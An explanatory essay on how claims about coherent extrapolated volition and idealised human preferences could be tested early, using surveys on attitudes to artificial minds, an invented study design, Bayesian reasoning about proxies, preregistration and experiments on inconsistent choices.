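# Testing claims about extrapolated human preferences before a full extrapolation is run

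## Preference extrapolation and the reasons to test claims about it early

Preference extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want under better conditions (their extrapolated preferences), such as with more knowledge, more time to reason, or a clearer view of their own motives. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain what makes something good for someone. Researchers also use it in AI alignment, the study of how to make advanced AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. A powerful system that did exactly what people asked would carry out their mistakes along with their wishes, and one proposed way to avoid this is to have it act on their extrapolated preferences.

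The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004 at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No current method can carry out a full extrapolation, which would compute the extrapolated preferences of everyone included. People still make claims about what the result would be, for instance that humanity would agree on many things, or that a selfish majority would vote itself privileges. Some of these claims have consequences that researchers might detect with surveys, experiments or predictive models long before any machine could run a full extrapolation.

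### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked but has not helped him, because Fred would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this informed choice of box B Fred's "volition", as opposed to his decision to ask for box A.

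A machine could in principle do what the friend does. Yudkowsky sketched the steps in a comment on an article co-written by crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong. In his example, a person is about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. The AI observes the person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that they will drink. The AI then separates what the person ultimately values from what they believe about the world, replaces the beliefs with more accurate ones, and runs the model again. This time the model predicts that they will not drink.

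Only one belief needs correcting in these cases. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account last updated in 2023, names three directions in which an extrapolation can go:

- More knowledge. A friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring lemonade because the friend would ask for it if they could see the shelf.
- More arguments considered. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time.
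- More self-knowledge. Someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, out of pure goodwill as they believe. A printout of their own emotions would reveal bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would drop the campaign.

The last direction also includes some added self-control, and Yudkowsky admits that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A researcher can supply small amounts of all three by giving people facts, time and arguments, or feedback about their own motives, which is why experiments can bear on the idea at all.

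CEV applies the same treatment to humanity as a whole. In the 2004 definition, an AI would act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes converge and support one another, taking into account both how strong the wishes are and how many people share them. People's extrapolated wishes would also determine which of their desires the procedure considers and how its result is interpreted. Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic", whose first task is to find out what arrangement people would want, which might not be CEV.

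### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolations deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky described these differences with three quantities, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

Spread is how unpredictable the result of extrapolating a person's preferences is. There is no spread if you will certainly want a banana tomorrow, but there is some if you have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on things nobody can know or compute. Spread grows with the size of the change in the person. Yudkowsky imagines a hunter-gatherer named Fred and asks what computer code he would write for a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of teaching before he could write any, and small differences in those years would probably lead him to write a different AI.

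Muddle is the degree to which the extrapolated preferences contradict themselves. For example, you would not want a banana if you got it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Fred is muddled about the boxes if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be outraged to find box A empty.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated preference to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in hindsight. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and made up this reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies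 killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. This hope will deepen over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, although today's Fred would protest.

A present person cannot understand an extrapolated preference at long distance. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. In his view, distance and spread should weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning.

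Distance also limits what an early test can measure. A study can give people a briefing and a weekend of discussion, which covers short distances and perhaps the beginning of medium ones. It cannot produce Fred as he would be many years later, and participants cannot report preferences they would not understand. Surveys therefore cannot test claims about what humanity would want at long distance.

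### Full-information and ideal-advisor theories

Moral philosophers made the same basic move long before Yudkowsky. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Marrying him would not be good for her. Full-information theories therefore identify a person's good with what she would want if she were fully informed about her options. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link to what moves her and that her informed motivations are better than her uninformed ones.

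The theories differ over how much to improve the person. Richard Brandt, as Murphy (1999) points out, required only knowledge of established facts. Peter Railton required full information and freedom from errors of reasoning. He also defined a person's good as what the informed version would want the *actual* person to want, rather than what it would want for itself. This matters because someone going to the cinema has good reason to look up the starting time, but their fully informed counterpart already knows it and doesn't want to look it up. The counterpart therefore works better as an adviser than as a model to copy. Rosati (1995) named the whole family "Ideal Advisor" theories.

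Michael Smith's version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), comes closest to CEV's concern with agreement. Smith holds that a state of affairs is desirable if everyone whose desires could survive reasoned criticism would converge on wanting it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that his argument for expecting such convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each work their beliefs and desires into a stable whole, taking the other's premises into account. One becomes a utilitarian and the other a contractualist (someone who grounds morality in principles people could agree to), and Smith could not say which of them had gone wrong without assuming the answer. He now looks for a different argument, based on the nature of agency.

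Smith's concession weakens CEV less than it might seem to. CEV needs agreement only among existing humans, and only on some matters, whereas Smith needed all possible reasoners to converge because he wanted moral facts that hold for everyone. He has withdrawn an a priori reason to expect agreement, but whether people's views move closer together as they learn and reflect is still an empirical question.

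crazy88 and a co-author point out a second difference. Ideal-advisor theories try to define what is good for a person, so they must give a plausible answer in every case. An AI would use extrapolation to find out what is good for a person, so the method only needs to be reasonably accurate. Some objections to ideal-advisor theories still apply. A person's idealised selves at different times may give conflicting advice, and an idealised self might consider the ordinary one so limited that it would be better off dead. Sobel mentions another common complaint, that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised agent would want. That is a problem for an AI, which has to act on the answer, even if it isn't for a philosopher who wants only a definition.

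### What a full extrapolation would need

Yudkowsky had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind, perhaps based on a complete or approximate readout of the brain's state. The procedure would then add new knowledge to the model, let it think for a year, and see what its opinions were after fifty years of growing up. It would have to do this for people in contact with one another, since nobody forms their views "alone in a padded cell". It would also need a more accurate picture of the world than those people have in order to correct their beliefs.

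Nobody has a model of this kind for even one person, and the task is not yet well defined. Yudkowsky concedes that terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden, and he expects that an AI would have to learn their meaning because programmers could not write it down. He considers CEV far too hard a goal for a first advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that performs limited tasks. Some obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power. Physical randomness rules out an exact forecast of anyone's development, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person with moral claims.

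A population may, however, be easier to predict than an individual. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagined an approximate extrapolation that gave 99% confidence that a perfect one would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. He also wondered whether guesses about present-day individuals, based on very crude models and very little information, might be enough "to correctly predict some aspects". Any early test relies on this hope, but he offered no evidence for it.

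### Reasons for testing early

The most direct reason is that the case for adopting CEV already contains predictions about its output. Yudkowsky argues that animal-rights activists need not fight for control of the procedure, because most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals and a small minority strongly opposed to it should therefore prevail. That prediction could be false, and so could the more general hope that people care about being fair. In 2004 he took seriously the possibility that only 20% of humanity does, in which case the other 80% might permit the creation and torture of artificial minds. He had the impression that most people want to be better than they are, but called his own grounds for it "worthless reasoning". Even modest evidence would be better, and it would be most useful before developers and governments had committed themselves.

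Anyone running an extrapolation must also decide whose preferences to include. Yudkowsky would include all living humans, even infants and uncontacted tribes, but not other mammals or the dead. He argues partly that wrongly excluding animals would do no harm, because the extrapolation would protect them anyway if nearly everyone would come to care about them after enough thought. Evidence on whether concern for animals rises as people learn and reflect is directly relevant to whether that condition holds. Someone who thinks animals matter whatever humans conclude would want to see this evidence before accepting the humans-only version. The rest of his argument concerns fairness among the people who could support or oppose the project, which measurement can't settle.

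Early checks can also catch a procedure that gives absurd results. One way to combine extrapolated people is to let them bargain, on the understanding that if talks fail, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this can give a few malicious participants great power over the outcome. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail, the others face a 99% chance of heaven (+1) and a 1% chance of hell (−100), for an average of −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would give the malicious 1% almost anything to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky accepted the point in 2023 and added that anyone who could not reliably see it, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. In a short summary of his posts, Cederborg observes that the flaw had gone unnoticed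 for more than a decade.

Finding it took only arithmetic, but whether 1% of people are really like that is an empirical question. Cederborg and Chi argue in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that such work is dangerously neglected, and report that no research project was dedicated to it when they wrote.

### The case for leaving the output to the procedure

In 2004 Yudkowsky himself advised against speculating about what CEV would decide. He thought such arguments were enjoyable but useless, and that they distracted from the technical problem of building a safe AI at all. On the mailing list where much of the discussion took place, he asked people to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours of speculation, or $1,000 for a permanent pass. He also distrusted the guesses themselves. People tend to imagine something dreadful that others might want and then recoil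 from it, he wrote, whereas the extrapolation would draw on the part of them that recoils.

These are good objections to speculation but much weaker objections to measurement. The second almost supports measurement, since a study of what people choose after learning the facts does not depend on anyone's imagination. Yudkowsky exempted anyone pointing out a problem with the proposal, although he threatened to bill people who disguised their speculation as a problem.

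Yudkowsky's later account raises a more serious difficulty. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it, and he hopes that people with opposed values could agree on CEV in the same way. He notes that this is easier while the answer is unknown. A credible forecast that CEV would favour one side's values could therefore drive the other side away, or tempt whoever controls the system to override a result they dislike. But people who agree without knowing the likely result may withdraw once they see what they agreed to, and by then the system may be running.

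Yudkowsky also gives a reason to use the results carefully. If an extrapolation procedure finds that people have no coherent wish to avoid being killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, its designers should conclude that the procedure is faulty and rethink it. But he would not want a project to go through a dozen definitions of CEV this way, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

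## Turning a claim about idealised preferences into a testable prediction

Nobody can check a claim about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) against CEV's output, because that output doesn't exist. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a different target for AI alignment, treats this as a weakness of CEV. Developers can already check whether an AI is accurate or competent by comparing its answers with the world, but checking what humanity would want requires solving the whole extrapolation problem.

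Researchers can still test some consequences of the claim. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) describes finding out what a person would want on reflection as mostly a problem of predicting the preferences of "alternative versions of ourselves". Someone who has read a briefing and argued about it for a weekend is one such version of themselves. A claim about the full extrapolation becomes testable once its supporters say what it implies such people would want, and which answers would count against it.

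### The worry about artificial people

The "selfish bastards" problem in Yudkowsky's later account of CEV is a good example of a claim to test. He imagines that 90% of people, under any reasonable extrapolation, would endorse a world where they had rights themselves but could own artificial people and hurt them. He also supposes that they would gain so much from this that their wishes would outweigh everyone else's objections, even under a rule that gives extra influence to people who care strongly. He does not say how likely this hypothetical is.

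If the claim were true, the people building the system would lose their main reasons for giving everyone an equal say, since fairness to the 90% would harm the artificial people. Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately and letting them approve or reject the result for humanity. If they reject it, the AI runs the extrapolation again without those parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down. Whether a project needs such an elaborate safeguard depends partly on how likely the scenario is.

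No study could contradict the claim as Yudkowsky words it. The phrase "any reasonable extrapolation" doesn't specify which procedures count, so anyone who dislikes a result can reply that the participants were not idealised enough. The claim also doesn't separate owning from hurting, or how many people want something from how much they want it.

### Stating the test

A usable prediction specifies six things. The design below is invented, and a real study might choose differently on every point.

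1. The population: adults in Brazil, India and the United States, in samples that match each country's census.
2. The options: one law lets people own artificial people who can feel pain, and hurt them as they like. The other lets people create them but forbids both owning and hurting them. Participants choose between the laws and then answer separate questions about owning and hurting.
3. The ideal conditions: more knowledge (what scientists know about suffering in such beings), more arguments (the best case for each law) and more self-knowledge (feedback on contradictions among the participant's own answers).
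4. The proxy: the law that participants choose in private after two days under these conditions. A randomly chosen control group spends the two days on an unrelated subject and then makes the same choice.
5. The predicted change: acceptance of the permissive law is at least five percentage points higher in the informed group than in the control group.
6. The result that would count against the claim: acceptance is at least five points lower in the informed group. Anything in between is inconclusive.

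The predicted rise depends on acceptance starting low. If 20% of the control group accept the permissive law and 90% would accept it after a full extrapolation, then learning and reflection must at some point raise acceptance by 70 points, and a fall would be some evidence against the claim. If 95% of the control group already accept it, no rise is required, and the study should test whether acceptance stays near 90%. The researchers need to write down both predictions in advance.

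Existing surveys suggest that people start with different views on owning AIs and hurting them. For *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) of the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, questioned 1,232 US adults in late 2021. About 75% agreed that sentient AIs, meaning AIs that can feel, deserve respect, and 48% would include them in the "moral circle" of beings whose interests count. Respondents opposed torturing sentient AIs, but most endorsed the subservience of AIs to humans, on an item inspired by an essay that compares robots to slaves. They were also less willing to ban making sentient AIs work without their consent than to ban developing sentient AIs at all, though Pauketat and colleagues suspect that some people do not think the word "consent" applies to an AI. A single question about owning and hurting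 would therefore mix something many people accept with something most reject. These are first responses, so a study can use them as a starting point, but they do not show what people would think after reflection.

The choice of population can matter as much as the wording. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of US adults who were asked the same questions in late 2024. The polling company Ipsos recruited 1,099 people, and another 1,510 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Although the researchers used Prolific's "representative sample" option, the two samples gave significantly different answers on 82% of the items. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample, a larger gap than the five-point effect in the invented study. Prolific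 participants also showed less moral concern for AIs. Age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that difference, so reweighting the sample would not have removed it. CEV would include every living human, and a US sample of either kind provides little evidence about most of them.

The ideal conditions need the most care, because researchers can easily build the answer into them. A briefing that calls the permissive law cruel would lower acceptance without making participants wiser. Asking participants to imagine themselves as the kind of person they admire would have the same effect if the instructions implied that admirable people are kind to machines. One safeguard is to have supporters and opponents of the claim each write half of the material, with both sides approving the facts.

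Counting how many people accept the permissive law does not test the second half of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the majority's gains outweigh the minority's objections. CEV also weighs the strength of people's wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity overrides a minor, muddled one held by 60%. A study could therefore find that 80% accept the permissive law and still not show that it would prevail. To compare the gains with the objections, researchers would have to measure what people would give up to get the law they prefer.

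### Which claims are easiest to test

Claims about a direction of change are the easiest to test, and the invented study tests one. Researchers only have to give some people more of an ideal condition than others and compare the two groups, without knowing where a full extrapolation would end up. If they assign people to the groups at random, any initial differences between the groups' members are due to chance.

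Lima, Kim and Ryu (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,270 internet users. The participants opposed most of the 11 rights they were asked about, but favoured protecting AIs and robots from cruelty. Their views became more positive after they read about non-human entities that already have rights, or read statements correcting common myths about the proposal. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that similar information, about non-humans with legal personhood such as corporations, changed the minds of 16.6% of those who had opposed granting it to AIs. This is mild evidence against the worry, since learning more made people more generous. But Lima and colleagues also found that the style in which they introduced the subject significantly affected opinions, so some of the change may be due to how the facts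 were presented rather than to the facts themselves.

A claim that almost everyone would reject an outcome is also fairly easy to test, because a modest number of dissenters is enough to refute it. Suppose someone claims that fewer than 1% of people would, on reflection, let others torture artificial people for fun. If a random sample of 300 informed people contains no dissenters, the true share is probably below 1%. If it contains 30, the claim is probably false. Rejections also require less extrapolation than positive plans. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred has never seen a paperclip and cannot design an AI, but he already would not want one that fills the solar system with paperclips.

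Testing rejections is difficult for two reasons. First, careless answers can look like dissent, and they are common in surveys. In one experiment on attitudes to AI, described below, 20 of 276 participants (about 7%) failed a simple attention check. No survey can confirm 99% agreement unless the researchers remove answers like these. Second, people can be nearly unanimous and still wrong by their own later standards. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A survey of them would have found overwhelming rejection, and more knowledge and argument would have weakened it. A study of rejection therefore also needs an informed group and a control group, to show whether the rejection persists as people learn more.

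Convergence between people is harder to test because it concerns the gaps between them. Suppose 30% of one country and 70% of another accept the permissive law, and a programme of facts and arguments raises both figures by ten points. Opinion has moved in the same direction in both countries, but they are as far apart as before. A researcher therefore has to recruit groups that disagree at the start and measure the gap between them before and after the programme. People who spend two days in the same room may agree because one of them is persuasive or because disagreeing is unpleasant. CEV does extrapolate people in contact with one another, so social influence is not simply an error to remove. Still, the result would be more convincing if groups that had never met moved towards the same answer.

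The hardest claims to test are those about a specific positive goal, such as that humanity would want to create billions of artificial people and live with them as equals. Participants can only choose from the futures they are offered, and they might prefer one that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky expects people's extrapolated wishes to overlap much less on such matters. In his example, people agree about not becoming paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. He also requires more consensus for an AI to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to rule a narrow range out. A study would therefore have to find stronger agreement on a harder question, often about a goal that participants could not yet understand.

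### The bridge assumption

Even a perfectly run study measures only its proxy. Drawing a conclusion about CEV from it requires a bridge assumption that the proxy moves in the same direction as the full extrapolation would. In the invented study, the assumption is that if two days of facts and arguments make people less willing to accept the permissive law, a full extrapolation would too. This could be false, because people might become kinder over two days out of a wish to look kind, then spend the next fifty years finding reasons why artificial people do not matter morally.

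An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a probability of 0.6 that the proxy tracks the full extrapolation. When it does, the study gives the right answer 90% of the time. When it does not, either answer is equally likely. Call a result positive if it is the one the claim predicts. The probability of a positive result is then:

- if the claim is true, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
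- if the claim is false, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

A positive result is therefore 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the prior odds by 2.85. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.50 had odds of 1 to 1, which become 2.85 to 1, or a probability of 0.74. Someone who began at 0.10 would move to only 0.24.

Now suppose the researchers recruit a huge sample and eliminate every error of measurement. When the proxy tracks the extrapolation, the study is now always right, but the other 40% of the probability is unaffected. A positive result has a probability of 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.20 if it is false, so the ratio rises only to 4. No sample size can raise it further. Repeating the same study has the same limit, because every repetition relies on the same bridge. (Combining different proxies raises separate questions, which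 a later section discusses.) A better bridge does more good than a bigger sample:

| Probability that the proxy tracks the extrapolation | Accuracy when it does | Ratio for a positive result | A prior of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 2.85 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 4.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 9 | 0.90 |

It is generous to assume that both answers are equally likely when the proxy does not track the extrapolation. In studies about artificial people, participants know which answer sounds decent and have an obvious motive to give it. Suppose that, when the proxy fails, 90% of studies find people rejecting the permissive law, whatever they would come to want. A study in which people reject the law then lowers the probability of Yudkowsky's scenario from 0.50 to 0.32, compared with 0.26 under the original assumptions. A study in which people accept it raises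 the probability from 0.50 to 0.85. Reassuring results should therefore count for less here than alarming ones.

Nobody can measure the figure of 0.6 directly, since that would require a full extrapolation for comparison, but researchers can check shorter steps of the same kind. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives a very small example. If a person agrees that dogs are man's best friend and that people's friends should not be harmed, one could extrapolate that they would also agree that dogs should not be harmed. Asking them would test this. On a larger scale, researchers could test whether people's opinions after an hour's briefing predict their opinions after a month of discussion. If the earlier opinions often predict the wrong direction, nobody should trust two days to predict fifty years. If they usually predict the right one, the fifty-year prediction is somewhat more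 credible, although its longest step is still untested.

Experiments on artificial minds that use fictional cases also need a way to connect their results to reality. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described a fictional assistant called Corion to US participants from Prolific. In the experiment on sentience, which had 256 participants after exclusions, some read that Corion feels pleasure when a cool breeze enters the room, and others read that it feels nothing. The descriptions strongly affected ratings of Corion's capacity to feel, which averaged 69 out of 100 in the first group and 6 in the second. But the effect on moral consideration for AIs in general was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that in earlier work, too, AIs with subjective experience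 got more moral consideration than other AIs, but the increase was smaller than one might expect.

This result is weak evidence against the hope that people will protect artificial minds as soon as they learn that those minds can suffer. Participants learned about one imaginary machine and then answered questions about AIs in general, and they presumably still believed that most AIs could feel nothing. Someone who had come to know many artificial people might respond very differently.

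### Registering predictions before seeing the data

Researchers can publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analyses before collecting any data, a practice called preregistration. Without it, they can search the results, even in good faith, for whichever measure or subgroup supports their view.

The Corion experiments show how the choice of measure can decide the result. The researchers had registered the prediction that describing an AI as sentient would increase moral consideration, which they measured with two questionnaires. On the questionnaire about whether considerations such as fairness apply to AIs, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = .036, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 3.6% of the time if the description had no effect). On the questionnaire about the acceptable treatment of AIs, the difference was just short of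 significance at the usual 5% threshold (p = .054). Pauketat and colleagues reported both results, but a less careful team could have published only one and claimed either a clear success or no effect, depending on which it chose.

The earlier calculation can quantify how much this freedom weakens the evidence. Suppose researchers use two measures with independent errors and report a positive result if either is positive. The ratio falls from 2.85 to 2.16. With five measures it falls to 1.56, and a prior of 0.50 rises to only 0.61. Readers who see only the successful measure will believe the evidence is much stronger than it is.

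Registering numerical predictions also helps researchers notice when a result is surprising. Before the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues recorded their predictions as 80% credible intervals, ranges they expected to contain the true answer 80% of the time. They did this partly to find out where researchers misjudge the public, because unexpectedly strong opposition to AI rights would be a reason to study its causes. The public gave sentient AIs more moral consideration than the researchers had expected, a result that would have been easy to call obvious afterwards if they hadn't recorded their predictions.

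Other teams still have to repeat a preregistered study, because preregistration does not make its findings true. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* warns that its figures on support for AI rights are very uncertain, partly because a similar Sentience Institute survey about factory farming failed to replicate.

Registration is especially important for claims about extrapolated preferences, because people can always object, with some truth, that the participants were not idealised enough. Both sides should therefore record, before the study, how likely they think it is that the proxy tracks the full extrapolation. Someone who recorded 0.6 cannot then quietly lower it to 0.1 after an unwelcome result, so that the same study moves their credence from 0.50 to only 0.54. They may still revise this estimate, but they will have to give a reason.

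## Choosing how to treat one person's inconsistent preferences

In the invented study of artificial people, each participant has one answer, which facts and arguments may then change. But some people have several answers that contradict each other. Yudkowsky imagines someone choosing pizza who would take onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. This person has no favourite, because for each topping there is another they would rather have. Nor can their preferences be described by a utility function, which gives every option a number so that the person always picks the option with the higher number. Onions would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple than mushrooms, and mushrooms than onions, which is impossible.

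Real people make circular choices too. Experimenters can produce them by picking three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. Suppose a diner called Ana scores the toppings out of ten as follows, and decides between any two by looking at the quality on which they differ most:

| | Flavour | Freshness | How filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Pineapple | 1 | 9 | 5 |
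| Mushrooms | 5 | 1 | 9 |

Ana prefers onions to pineapple by eight points on flavour, pineapple to mushrooms by eight on freshness, and mushrooms to onions by eight on how filling they are. Each choice looks sensible on its own, and she may never notice that her preferences form a cycle.

### Four ways to choose a pizza

Yudkowsky suggests four ways to help such a person. With a few invented details about Ana, they lead to different pizzas:

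- Offer all three toppings at once and give Ana the one she picks. Suppose freshness catches her eye when she sees them together, so she picks pineapple.
- Work out which pizza she would enjoy most, judging by the neurotransmitters in her brain. Ana is hungry, so this is the filling one, with mushrooms.
- Let her choose for herself and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Her choice then depends on what the kitchen has. If it has run out of mushrooms, she takes onions.
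- Predict what she would ask for after learning about preference reversals (changes in people's ranking of the same options when the question changes) and about her own circle. She might decide that flavour matters most and ask for onions. But if the explanation dwelt on how hungry she would be later, she might ask for mushrooms. Yudkowsky would return to one of the other three methods if the answer varied wildly with the explanation.

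"What Ana would want" therefore becomes a testable prediction only when someone says which method it refers to. The methods agree that she should not get a poisonous pizza. Yudkowsky also rules out refusing to help her because she has no utility function, and giving her green peppers, the helper's own favourite, if she likes them less than the other three. No one should give vegetarians pepperoni just because it would taste best to them, so even the method based on enjoyment has to respect a person's other values. A researcher could test the claim that Ana would refuse poison without choosing a method, but would have to choose one to test the claim that she would want pineapple.

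### Error, conflict or indeterminacy

A researcher who finds a circle like Ana's might treat it as an error. On this view, Ana really prefers one topping, and at least one of her choices doesn't reflect that preference. The obvious remedy is to show her the circle and let her correct it.

The researcher could instead treat it as a real conflict. Ana wants flavour, freshness and a full stomach, and no topping is best at all three, so someone has to weigh them. With equal weights, every topping scores 15. If flavour counts double, onions win with 24 points, but if freshness counts double, pineapple wins with 24. Giving each quality one vote does not help. Pineapple then beats onions, onions beat mushrooms and mushrooms beat pineapple, which is a circle in the opposite direction. (The same thing can happen when the votes belong to different people, a problem that Arrow's theorem generalises.)

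Alternatively, there may be no fact about which topping Ana prefers. If so, the researcher should report her preference as indeterminate, and under Yudkowsky's proposal an AI would not intervene.

The choice of treatment can change a study's result. Suppose that a study designed to detect a five-point effect asks 100 people to judge the law that lets owners hurt artificial people, once after a description that stresses owners' rights and once after a description that stresses suffering. Thirty accept the law both times, 40 reject it both times, and 30 accept it only after the description of owners' rights. A researcher who treats the inconsistent answers as indeterminate would report that between 30% and 60% accept the law. One who treats them as errors would ask those 30 people to reconsider. If ten settle on accepting the law and 20 on rejecting it, acceptance is 40%. One who treats them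 as conflicts might count whichever answer each person felt more strongly about. If 18 of the 30 felt more strongly about accepting the law, acceptance is 48%. The eight-point difference between the last two results is larger than the effect the study was designed to detect.

### Arguing with people about their choices

If people's inconsistencies are errors, we would expect people to want to correct them. Economists have tested this mostly with choices between lotteries, because they can state exactly what consistency requires in those choices. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, was an early subject. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave him a pair of choices, and Savage's answers violated a principle of his own theory.

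A common version of the problem uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice: risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery you take, so they should not affect your decision. Tickets 1 to 11 offer the same options in both choices, so you should take the safe lottery both times or the risky one both times. Allais thought the common pattern was reasonable, since only the safe lottery in the first choice guarantees a fortune. Savage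 reconsidered, changed his answer and concluded that he had corrected an error.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a version of the problem with hypothetical prizes, showed each of them an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern. This result was easy to doubt because there were so few participants and no real money, but a later experiment with 147 people and real prizes produced a similar one. In that experiment, 60 people violated the principle before reading an argument and 59 did so afterwards, though they were not all the same people. Of the original 60, 32 obeyed the principle after reading the argument in its favour, while 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for that pattern.

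The arguments on both sides turned out to be persuasive. If every participant had read only Savage's, the experimenters might have concluded that violations are errors that people gladly correct. People who are asked to revise their preferences should therefore be given material from both sides, just as they should in a briefing.

### Asking people which rules they accept

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* identifies only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people violate such principles by mistake or on purpose.

 

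The 2026 paper traces one of the two main designs to Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people in advance which rules they wanted to follow, rather than arguing with them.

The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first looked at six rules illustrated with coloured circles. One was transitivity, the rule that Ana breaks, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Participants could let a rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves, with real money at stake. They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each case where they had broken a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

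About 85% of participants accepted each rule, but accepting a rule did not make them any more likely to follow it. To check whether people would agree to anything an experimenter showed them, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 11% accepted these. The table shows what people did about the violations, in percentages that do not always add up to 100 because of rounding:

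| Rule | Violations | Kept the inconsistency | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

The results for transitivity suggest that many people in Ana's position would want to break the circle. Participants changed their choices in two thirds of cases and dropped the rule in only 5%. Obedience does not explain this well, because nobody changed their choices to fit the reversed version of transitivity, although only 22 cases tested this.

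The evidence is weaker for independence, a rule closely related to Savage's principle. It requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. When participants' choices violated independence, they changed them to fit the rule 31% of the time. The rate was also 31% for the reversed version of the rule, even though participants had initially accepted independence three times as often.

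The online participants also answered questions with tempting wrong answers, which measure how readily people stop to reflect. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that more reflection would lead everyone to accept independence.

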